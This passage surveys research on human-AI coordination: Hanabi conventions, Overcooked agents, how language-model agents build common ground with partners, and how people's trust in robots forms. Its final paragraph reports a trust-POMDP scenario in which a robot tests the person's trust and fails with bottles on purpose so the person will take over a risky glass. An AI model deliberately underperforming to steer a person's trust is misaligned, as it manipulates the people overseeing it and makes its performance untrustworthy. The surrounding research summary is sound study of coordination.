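If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues warn that the gap does not show that the player understood this extra information or that the two shared a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap. In one of their simulations, a player that followed a fixed rule of playing the hinted card reached +15.5 with such a partner.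 The records from hanab.live also can't rule out outside information, such as chat between the players.

A gap of zero is equally ambiguous. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card unless they were certain it would fit, so their own plays had a gap of zero whatever their human partners were trying to convey. Most of the rule-based AI pairs' plays were also certain to succeed, which is the main reason their overall gap is so small.

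A larger gap does not mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 but failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional and Outer almost never failed. The groups in the table also differ in more than their conventions. The human pairs came from a community that publishes and teaches its own conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the plays with AI partners, and giving each participant equal weight lowers the gap for those plays from 16.4 to 14.6.

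### Hints about a different card

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, broke the gap down by situation to find which conventions people and agents share. The most important one for level 5 is to play a card as soon as the partner has named its colour. These plays looked as if they would fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% did, and they account for about three quarters of level 5's total gap. People used the same convention about equally well, with a gap of 40.9 points here, compared with 40.3 for level 5.

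The largest difference came from indirect reference, in which a hint about one card leads the partner to play another. In a human convention called the finesse, for example, the partner should play the card in an agreed position in their hand. When people played a card after a colour hint about a different one, the gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5, and people made such plays about nine times as often as level 5 did. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed to. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these cards would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

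No Off-Belief level came close to people here. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be the reason. Each level reads a hint as if the level below had given it. If agents at the level below never use a hint about one card to prompt the play of another, the next level has no examples to learn from. The comparison rests on only 238 human plays, but a second collection of games from the same website showed the same pattern.

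People also relied on conventions earlier in the game. In the first five turns, their gap was 18.3 points, compared with 6.8 for level 5. This makes sense for players who already know a common system. Yet the agents scored better overall, averaging 24.16 at level 5, compared with 18.52 for the human pairs. An agent can therefore be the stronger player and still misread a human partner.

Conventions can also lower scores when only one partner uses them. Levels 2 to 5 worked well together, but level 1 averaged only 19.33 points with level 5, compared with 21.09 with a copy of itself. After a colour hint from level 1, level 5's plays failed 13.3% of the time, because level 5 treated the hint as a signal to play when it implied much less.

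Removing a convention does less damage than its share of the gap might suggest. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from playing a card straight after a colour hint, it lost about 2 points per game, because it usually waited a turn and played the card then. It lost 5.8 points only when they barred it from ever playing cards it knew by colour alone. They also blocked eight situations that contributed heavily to the gap. The losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84, presumably because the agents had fewer other ways to convey the same information.

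### Testing agents with imitations of people

Cross-play between AI agents can't show whether an agent understands a finesse. Games with people could show this, but they are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial players that imitate people. They first trained a network to predict people's moves in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live. This imitator did badly in unfamiliar situations, and when it played with a copy of itself, it lost all its lives in 11% to 18% of games. They then improved it through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. The resulting human proxies almost never lost all their lives, and they still predicted a person's next move correctly 63% of the time.

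Anyone can enter an agent in the challenge, which consists of 1,000 games with the proxies. Entrants can train on only 1,858 of the two-player games and can't download the proxies, so they can't tune an agent to them. The first two-player results included these:

| Agent | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Agent trained as a partner for an imitator | 19.41 |
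| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Imitator trained on the released games | 2.12 |

The proxies score an average of 22.76 when they play with one another. Off-Belief Learning came closest to this score without using any human games. The imitator came last, even though it predicted people's moves better than the Off-Belief agent did. Its good predictions of what people usually do were not enough once the game reached positions outside its small set of examples.

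The proxies may also be missing some human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that agents trained to imitate people kept the conventions that humans and Off-Belief agents share but lost those specific to humans, such as indirect reference. If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, an agent could score well without learning what a finesse means. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test of their proxies would be games with people.

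### Language models as Hanabi players

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi. Describing the human conventions in its prompt nearly doubled its score, but its median score was still zero, so it lost all its lives in at least half of its 100 games.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. In this test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in two-player games. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life and paired the model with a copy of itself. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

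Some of the models' mistakes came from losing track of what the cards could be, not from conventions. In one version of the test, software listed the remaining possibilities for each card. When the models had to track these themselves, using notes carried over from turn to turn, o3's average fell by about 1.2 points and the averages of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 3.7. A player who forgets the literal content of earlier hints is unlikely to work out what else they meant.

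However, different language models did not seem to have incompatible private conventions. In the version with notes, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, whereas mixed teams of self-play agents usually do much worse than teams of either kind alone. This comparison covered only one pair of models. Language models may start with similar conventions because they learned from much of the same human writing, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test this.

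Training can also help. Ramesh and colleagues used ratings of individual moves to train a model with only 4 billion parameters, which raised its average score by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini.

### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Clashing conventions are only one possible reason an agent fails with a new partner. Many studies of human-AI coordination use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering onion soup. Both can see the whole kitchen, yet agents trained through self-play often do badly with people.

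In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) noticed that some agents stopped making progress when a human player left plates on several counters. The agents could still have carried out every remaining step. They seemed to fail because they had never seen a kitchen in that state.

For example, in a small guessing game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always name the animal from the bulb without a convention. But if Bob trains only with an Alice who always presses the third button, he never sees the other bulbs and doesn't learn what they mean. He will then fail with a new Alice who presses a different button, even though every button identifies the animal equally well.

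To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked was of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately. At intervals, they recorded games between the agents and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued to train only with itself, but started its games from these saved states. The agents therefore saw kitchens as other agents leave them, without training alongside those agents. In two of the five kitchens, agents already worked well with partners they had not trained with. The table shows the average rewards in the other three.

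| Kitchen | Standard training, with a copy | Standard training, with a stranger | Varied starting states, with a copy | Varied starting states, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states caused most of the failures, so the original game is a poor test of coordination. Scores with strangers improved greatly, but gaps of 44 and 71 points remained in two of the kitchens, so other causes may have contributed. The strangers in this experiment were other AI agents.

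A later experiment with people supports the same conclusion. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent trained with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens. In two kitchens it had never trained in, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of the five other agents tested. Both players could see everything, so the result doesn't show how the agent would perform with hidden information.

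### Kitchens with unequal information

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that wide experience would not be enough. Each cook can see only the nearby part of the kitchen, and in the new layouts only one of them can see which recipe to make. In some layouts, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to both, but doing so loses points. Other layouts have no button, so the partners have to find a code by trying things and seeing whether a delivery succeeds. A third group has no button and gives the uninformed cook no feedback, so that cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients the partner puts in the pot.

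Self-play agents found ways to avoid the penalty for pressing the button, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. In the simplest layout with a button, they averaged 154 with their own partner and −55 with a stranger. Varied starting states raised the score with strangers only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. Varied starting states helped much more in the simplest layout where cooks learn the recipe by watching. They raised the score with strangers there from 36 to 112, perhaps because an onion in the pot means much the same whoever put it there.

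Benintendi and colleagues used this last layout to test an addition to Other-Play. Each agent receives a map of its partner's attention, and training encourages both to attend to the same useful objects. In their five-card game, this let agents from different runs pick the same card 82% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In the kitchen, pairs from different runs averaged 132, compared with 117 for Other-Play alone. That difference is small given how much the runs varied.

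Gessler and colleagues had measured only 47 for Other-Play in this layout. Benintendi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on that result to a simpler change, centring each agent's view on the agent itself, so that it could no longer build conventions around fixed positions in the kitchen. They tested only AI partners. A person has no attention map to send, so a robot would have to estimate one, for example from the person's gaze.

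Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, address a different problem, a partner who often walks out of view. Their agent sees only a 7-by-7 square of cells around itself. From what it has seen so far, it estimates where the partner is now, where they will go and what they are likely to do. During training, software corrects these estimates using the partner's actual positions and actions, which the agent cannot access afterwards. The agent also trains with a wide range of simulated partners.

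In the most open of four kitchens, the agent averaged 249 with unfamiliar AI partners, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. Training with the better range of partners alone gave 182, and the estimates alone gave 183, so most of the gain came from combining them. In the kitchen that forced the cooks to depend on each other, the agent had almost no advantage. The estimates helped most with partners who spent the most time out of view. After a partner disappeared, the estimates influenced the agent's actions more, then less as the last sighting became out of date.

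Yang and colleagues also had 66 people play with this agent and two earlier ones in random order. People scored highest with the new agent and most often ranked it easiest to work with. The agent achieved this without any special code, just by better estimating where its partner was and predicting what they would do next.

### The same AI at two speeds

An AI can also be a difficult partner just because it acts at the wrong speed. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University and Como Research describe two studies with the same self-play agent in Overcooked. In the first, 91 people worked with the agent at its normal speed of one action per frame. In the second, 85 other people worked with it slowed to the pace of human players. The agent's policy was identical in both studies, so what it had learned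 about the task or about people could not explain any difference between them.

With the fast agent, people did more than the AI at every stage, and the partners hardly specialized. With the slowed agent, the AI mostly put onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

The better division of labour did not make the teams more successful. Roessling and colleagues compared human-AI teams with whichever did better, pairs of people or pairs of AIs. The human-AI teams delivered 13% as many soups as the better pairs in the first study and 75% as many in the second. But slowing the AI also slowed the AI pairs, so much of this improvement may come from an easier comparison. In both studies, human-AI teams did worse than pairs of people.

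The agent had trained only with partners that moved at its own speed, so a human partner's slower pace may have created situations it had never seen, much like the plates on unexpected counters. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents with partners of many speeds, but they have not yet tried this.

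## How language-model agents share information with people

A language-model agent can communicate with its partner in plain words, so the two don't need to have trained together or agreed on a code. But telling the partner a fact doesn't by itself make it common ground, because the partner may misread the message, and someone then has to notice the mistake and correct it.

### The grounding cycle

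Clark and Brennan called this joint work grounding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies it by sorting messages into four acts. If the robot tells the cook that the sauce is in the small pan, that is a presentation. The cook sees two small pans and asks, "Which one?" This is a request for clarification. The robot's answer, "The one with the lid", is a repair. The cook picks up the right pan and says "got it", which is an acceptance. From then on, either can say "the sauce pan" and expect the other to understand.

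The cook could also have accepted by just pouring the sauce, because a fitting next action shows that the listener understood. The amount of evidence the partners need depends on the task. The robot should get firmer confirmation before moving a pan of hot oil than before passing a spoon.

People also share the effort of communicating: a speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener ask questions, because this takes the pair less work than composing a perfect one. In experiments since the 1960s, people who repeatedly described unfamiliar shapes to each other settled on names for them and needed fewer words each time.

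How much partners can see affects how much they have to say. If a robot sees a cook reach for the wrong pan, it can speak up at once, but if it can't see this, it has to ask. Poelitz and colleagues recount a 2013 puzzle experiment by Gergle and colleagues, in which human pairs without a shared view of the work compensated by confirming more often, giving more detailed descriptions and asking more questions.

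Language models tend to skip parts of this cycle. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Shaikh and colleagues, in which models continuing existing dialogues produced fewer grounding acts than people and seemed to proceed as if common ground already existed. People may also do less grounding than usual with a machine. In a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was a machine.

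### When both partners are language models

Much of the detailed evidence on where the cycle fails comes from tests in which models exchange messages with each other. These tests are cheap and leave a complete record, but a person might ask a question that a second copy of the model would not produce.

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 conversations for each. The agents had 30 turns to solve a puzzle.

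| Puzzle | What each agent can see or do | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract shapes | One sees four shapes in order, and the other must pick them out of eight | 34% |
| Map | One sees a map with obstacles, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% |
| Scenes | Each sees a picture with two different objects missing, and they must find all four | 80% |

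Overall, the pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles. Hernandez and Wilson used GPT-4o to list 1,621 errors from the transcripts, then grouped them into six types with software that compares the meanings of texts.

| Category | Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Failing to check whether the work is right | 34.7% |
| Coordination | Vague, wordy or redundant messages | 17.4% |
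| Adaptation | Failing to use feedback | 21.2% |
| Adaptation | Losing track of progress | 15.1% |
| Perception | Faulty spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Perception | Misreading the image | 5.6% |

Errors in checking were the most common, but they appeared more often in successful conversations (89.3%) than in failed ones (70.3%), perhaps because successful pairs checked more often and so had more chances to make mistakes. Failure to use feedback was a much better predictor of failure, appearing in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones.

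In one conversation about abstract shapes, the agent choosing the shapes submitted the sequence C-B-E-F and learned that two of the four were wrong. It tried A-B-E-A, and again two were wrong. It then went back to C-B-E-F, which it already knew was not the answer. At least one of B and E had to be in the right position, because if both were wrong, the first result would mean that C and F were right, while the second would mean that A belonged in both of their places. The agents could have tested B and E one at a time.

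Hernandez and Wilson also saw agents give in when a partner disagreed, sometimes when the agents had been right. People working together more often make the opposite mistake and rely too much on their own point of view.

The researchers then added instructions aimed at the six types of error. These told the agents, for example, never to resubmit a failed answer and to change strategy after two failures. The average success rate rose to 70.5% in 200 new conversations. Success rates rose on all four puzzles, but no single puzzle had enough conversations to establish an improvement on its own. The agents received all the instructions together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped.

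GPT-4o may have overlooked errors in the transcripts for the same reasons it made them. The study appeared in November 2026 but tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current models.

In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with newer models. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6 and Llama-4 on four group tasks. In one, a guide has a map with a route on it and directs a follower whose map shows only landmarks. A Llama-4 guide told its follower to "continue south until you reach the area near 'stone wall'". It didn't check whether the follower could identify a stone wall, and it didn't correct the instruction after the misunderstanding arose.

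After every action, the researchers asked the agents how confident they were that they understood the shared task. In the table, both accuracy and confidence run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Route accuracy, standard condition | Confidence | Route accuracy, guide sees the drawing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
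| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Agents were about as confident when the route was almost entirely wrong as when it was almost perfect. An agent's confidence that it and its partner understand each other is therefore weak evidence that they do.

Letting the guide see the drawing helped three of the four models, GPT-5.5 the most. GPT-5.5's followers also began to correct themselves, as erasing, undoing and resetting rose from 0% to 36% of their drawing actions. The comparison needs some caution because the paper's set-up description and results conflict on whether the guide could already see the drawing in the standard condition.

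Chen and colleagues also tried telling agents about theories of collaboration, including grounding. In the standard map condition, this raised Claude's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.72 but lowered Qwen's from 0.52 to 0.32. In another task, agents had to choose a candidate by combining facts that only some of them held. Some agents seemed to treat the advice as a reason to be polite, and agreed early instead of asking what the others knew.

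An agent can also fail as a listener by taking a message too literally. If the cook tells the robot, "That pan is hot," a literal listener learns only that the pan is hot, while a pragmatic listener also infers why the cook said it and keeps its gripper away.

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied what kind of listeners language models are when partners know different things. In their task, three directors each see one side of a target structure made of toy blocks, and a builder, who sees only the board, places the blocks. In a recording of people doing this task, one director says only "the long". The builder asks about the colours, another director confirms that the bottom block is green, and the builder makes a move.

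VanderHoeven and colleagues define when an instruction is fully actionable. It must convey at least one fact that is true in the director's view and not yet true on the board. It must also score 1 on the measure

|U ∩ D| ÷ |U ∪ (D − W)|

U is the set of facts the instruction could convey, D is the set of facts in the director's view, and W is the set of facts already true on the board. Suppose three blocks are missing from a director's side, and each counts as one fact. An instruction that describes all three scores 1. If the wording also allows a fourth, mistaken reading, the score falls to 3/4. This standard is demanding because the builder moves only one block at a time, so a director who sensibly described just the next block would score 1/3.

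The researchers first tested the models with nothing hidden. A lone GPT-4.1-mini builder that saw every side and received three suggested moves per turn raised the structure's completion by 62.4 percentage points in 20 turns. A team of GPT-4.1-mini agents that could also see everything, but worked through spoken-style instructions, raised it by only 10.1 points. When each director's view was private, the team raised it by 5.8 points. Putting the instructions into words seems to have reduced progress more than hiding the views did, although the lone builder also had the suggested moves.

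Telling the builder to take messages at face value made no significant difference to the team with private views. Telling it to consider whether each message was true, relevant, clear and suitably detailed raised progress from 5.8 points to 8.7, a result of borderline statistical significance. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini by default interprets messages from another copy of itself more literally than pragmatically. When GPT-5.4-mini gave the instructions, the same builder made 7.9 points of progress without special prompting, and neither prompt changed this significantly. The newer model's instructions may have needed less interpretation.

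The pragmatic prompt helped only when the builder had a tool that interpreted each instruction and estimated how far the resulting move would advance the goal. Without the tool, the team made no progress. Few real tasks provide such a tool, since it requires information about the goal that the partners are still working out.

The two models used as builders in these comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, also handled some bad instructions better than others. False descriptions and instructions about a side that was already complete led to more failed moves, while putting two instructions in one message did almost no harm. The researchers ran additional games with the newer GPT-5.6-Luna.

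### When one partner is a person

An agent that works well with another AI may not work well with a person, who can watch what it does and may not have time to read its messages. In an early experiment, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked people to make burgers in a video-game kitchen with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. Each of the 68 participants in the results played with two versions of the agent, one with an extra module for inferring the person's intentions. Depending on the group, both the person and the agent could send messages, only one could, or neither could.

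The groups without messages scored highest, with an average best score of 177 without the module and 181 with it. The groups with two-way messages scored lowest, at 164 and 165. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. They said messaging added to their workload, and many paid more attention to what the agent did than to what it wrote.

The module raised the agent's average score from 115.5 to 136 in tests with a fixed AI partner. With human partners, it made no significant difference to the score, although people felt that the agent with the module understood them better. Since both partners could see each other at work, messages added little and took time away from cooking.

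*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a person and an agent on opposite sides of a table sort objects into four corner bins. The partners have reason to talk because each knows only some of the rules, such as which two objects belong in the same bin, and can reach only the bins on their own side. Asking for a rule, sharing one and moving an object all count as steps.

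The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to make four agents. One could ask for information and share it freely, one could ask but share only when asked, one could share but not ask, and one was silent. Thirty people played 12 games each without being told which agent they were playing with.

| Agent | Games solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and shares | 92.2% | 19.0 |
| Asks, and shares only when asked | 87.8% | 19.1 |
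| Only shares | 77.8% | 22.1 |
| Silent | 91.1% | 18.8 |

The silent agent did about as well as the one that could ask and share because it could guess. It averaged 3.64 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.92 for the other agent, which spent about 1.9 steps per game on messages. Messages therefore replaced failed placements almost one for one. Guessing did little harm in this game because a wrong placement wasted only one step. A silent agent would do much worse if its first mistake ruined the dish.

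People found the silent agent the most confusing and the agent that could both ask and share the least confusing. They sent each of these two agents about three messages per game, even though the silent one never answered. Silence may not be the only reason for the confusion. Peng and colleagues used the best-performing version of each agent, so the silent one acted without first writing out its reasoning, while the other three reasoned step by step.

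The agent that could only share did worst and solved fewer than half of the hardest games. Sharing something useful requires an agent to judge what the person doesn't know, whereas asking a useful question only requires it to know what it is missing. When copies of the share-only agent played each other without software to check their moves, 79% of their messages repeated something they had already shared.

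In both of these experiments, people could see the result of a move. Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when that evidence is missing. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on picture puzzles, half as the helper and half as the worker. The helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to find those pieces among 24, some of which looked alike. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in different arrangements.

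Pairs matched the target significantly more often when the helper could see the work. Neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles. The human pairs in Gergle's experiment made up for the missing view by talking more, but these pairs used about the same number of words in both conditions. When the person was the helper, both the person and GPT-4.1 made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view, even though they needed them more.

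In one of these conversations, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece, though it could have asked where the person had put the last one. In another conversation, with a shared view, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece it had just placed. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction.

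People did most of the adapting. As the worker, GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers that the person couldn't see. Some people then used these numbers in their own instructions, such as "put ID0 on 0,0". GPT-4.1 kept repeating long descriptions like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", which a person would soon have shortened to "the checkerboard".

Each combination of role and view had only ten people. The researchers compared their results with earlier studies of human pairs instead of testing human pairs on the same website. They used GPT-5.2 to label the messages. They expect other models, or the same model with different prompts, to behave differently.

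An agent might need to ask fewer questions if it could work out the person's goal from their actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* tested this in a pilot using its building task with private target views. Five graduate students worked with a robot arm that used GPT-5.4 nano and could talk with them.

All five participants finished the task with the language-model robot. They took an average of 5.2 steps when it estimated their goal and 6.4 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Average trust scores were also close, at 84.9 and 81.1. Four of the five gave up on a third version, which had learned through self-play, even though two of these self-play agents had completed the task together in all ten simulated attempts. Two language-model planners had completed it in six of ten.

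Each of these four studies tested only one main language model with people. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-5.4 nano is a small model that the researchers chose for its speed and low cost. The experiments therefore do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 check and repair their shared understanding with a person.

### Work that lasts for months

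A project can involve hundreds of conversations, and no one takes part in all of them. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It could read the teams' chats and documents, file software bugs and schedule meetings, sometimes without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

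The agent had broad technical abilities but struggled with each team's unwritten practices, which disrupted people's work. Users had no existing mental model of the agent, so each worked out separately what it was and how to treat it. They also felt it should earn its independence gradually.

The agent's design made it hard for people to tell what information it had. Each team's agent had its own memory, and people could hide a message or document from it with a tag. To protect privacy, the agent could not use information from private conversations in the team's chat. If a team member privately tells the agent that a deadline has moved, and it later draws up a schedule in the group chat, it will use the old date unless someone has repeated the news there. That team member may reasonably think the agent already has the new date.

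Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with a range of attitudes to the agent, so the interviews show what kinds of problem arose but not how common they were. The agent's developers are among the authors, but a separate group of researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The description of the agent's design does not name its underlying model.

Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as a project changes. They describe a loop in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and rebuilds it. Their evidence comes from two research teams and their own shared repository.

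A small team of scientists had an agent ask them structured questions, one at a time, before it analysed any data. Three team members each gave a different answer to one question, which exposed a hidden disagreement. The team settled such questions by talking them through, but much of that discussion never reached the agent. The team also had problems when one member passed agent-written code to a colleague with different expertise. The colleague could see what the code did but often not why the team had chosen that approach, which they needed to know to check the code or continue the work.

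The other team, which did machine-learning research, rebuilt its shared understanding at regular meetings. Between meetings, members could interpret the same goal slightly differently without realizing it. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

Recording more only partly solves the problem. Lindley and colleagues' repository held 186 meeting transcripts but not members' conversations with agents, so other members could miss decisions made in those conversations. They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which files that gave agents background on a project made them more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success.

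Checking every assumption would take too much time, so Lindley and colleagues suggest checking when a mistake would do serious harm or spread. These moments include actions that are hard to undo, handovers of responsibility and decisions that commit the team to one interpretation. An agent about to send a client a proposal based on a goal written in March should first ask whether the goal still holds, but it can fix the layout of a draft without asking. Lindley and colleagues have not yet tested this approach on new projects.

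## What mismatched beliefs do to trust and reliance

How closely a person checks an agent's work depends partly on how much they trust it. A cook who trusts the robot too much will miss mistakes they could have caught, while one who trusts it too little will redo jobs it has already done well. Calibrated trust, which matches what the robot can do, avoids both problems on average, but it may still be too high for some tasks and too low for others. The cook may trust the robot equally with plates and with hot oil when it handles only the plates well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues use "trust resolution" for how well the situations in which a person trusts a system match those it can handle.

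### How unseen outcomes distort trust

Suppose the robot fetches ingredients from the pantry. The cook thinks the robot is equally likely to be careful, bringing the right item 95% of the time, or careless, bringing it 70% of the time. After ten trips without a mistake, the odds that the robot is careful are (0.95 ÷ 0.70)¹⁰, or about 21 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95.

If the cook notices only half of the robot's mistakes, because salted butter looks much like unsalted, a careful robot will seem to be right on 97.5% of trips and a careless one on 85%. Ten trips without a visible mistake then give odds of only about 3.9 to 1 that the robot is careful, a probability of 0.80. A cook who forgets about the unseen mistakes will still put it at 0.95. If the cook can see none of the mistakes, the probability should stay at 0.5.

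More experience does not correct this error. If the robot is careless and the cook counts every trip without a visible mistake as a success, the cook will grow more and more certain that the success rate is about 85% when it is actually 70%.

Good actions can also look like mistakes. Suppose the cook can see every real mistake, but on one of the ten trips the robot leaves the cream behind because it has gone off. The cook didn't see the date on the carton, so they count the trip as a failure, and their probability that the robot is careful falls to 0.72. If the robot mentions the date, the probability returns to 0.95.

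Small failures are especially easy to miss. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers, judges caught a problem 82% of the time when a run had failed at least four checks, but only 32% of the time when it had failed one. Most of the failed runs had failed only one check. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models this kind of difference by making the effect of a robot's success or failure on trust depend partly on how visible the task is.

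The cook's own behaviour also limits what they can learn. If they take over whenever the robot reaches for something breakable, they never find out whether the robot would have dropped it. Low trust can therefore last a long time, even when the robot is good at the job.

### The trust-POMDP

A robot could choose its actions with the person's trust in mind, but it can't observe that trust directly. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore made trust part of the hidden state in a POMDP. In their task, a robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. The team's rewards are:

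| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state is a pair (x, θ). The robot can see x, which records what is still on the table. The person's trust, θ, is a number from 1 to 7, and the robot keeps a probability for each level. After an outcome e, such as a success with a bottle, trust changes as follows:

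θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑθₜ + βₑ, σₑ)

The new level is drawn from a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the old one, and each kind of outcome has its own coefficients. Trust then determines the person's belief b that the robot will succeed with a given object, and b determines the probability that they let it try:

b = S(γθ + η)

P(let it try) = S(b × r_success + (1 − b) × r_failure)

S(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The coefficients γ and η differ between objects, and the two r values come from the reward table. The last formula implies that a loss of confidence matters most for the glass:

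| Belief that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficients by having 222 people watch videos of the robot online, choose whether to intervene, and rate their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. When people took over, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly, as expected if they learned nothing about what the robot could do. The model predicted people's choices a little better than one in which their beliefs never changed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had more coefficients to adjust.

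The resulting trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last, while a comparison robot ignored trust and went straight for the glass. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention lowered the team's score. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass with the trust-aware robot. In a second experiment, 20 people worked with a real robot arm, and with the trust-aware version they never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments.

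Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass only after people had seen it succeed with safer objects. People intervened more often with the other robot at the start, but when they let it move the glass, that early success raised their trust a great deal.

The researchers then considered a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should take over. They also reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The robot's best plan was to reach for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person let the robot take it, their trust was probably high, so the robot deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass, when the person was then likely to take over. If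 the person took over the can, the robot had no need to fail deliberately.

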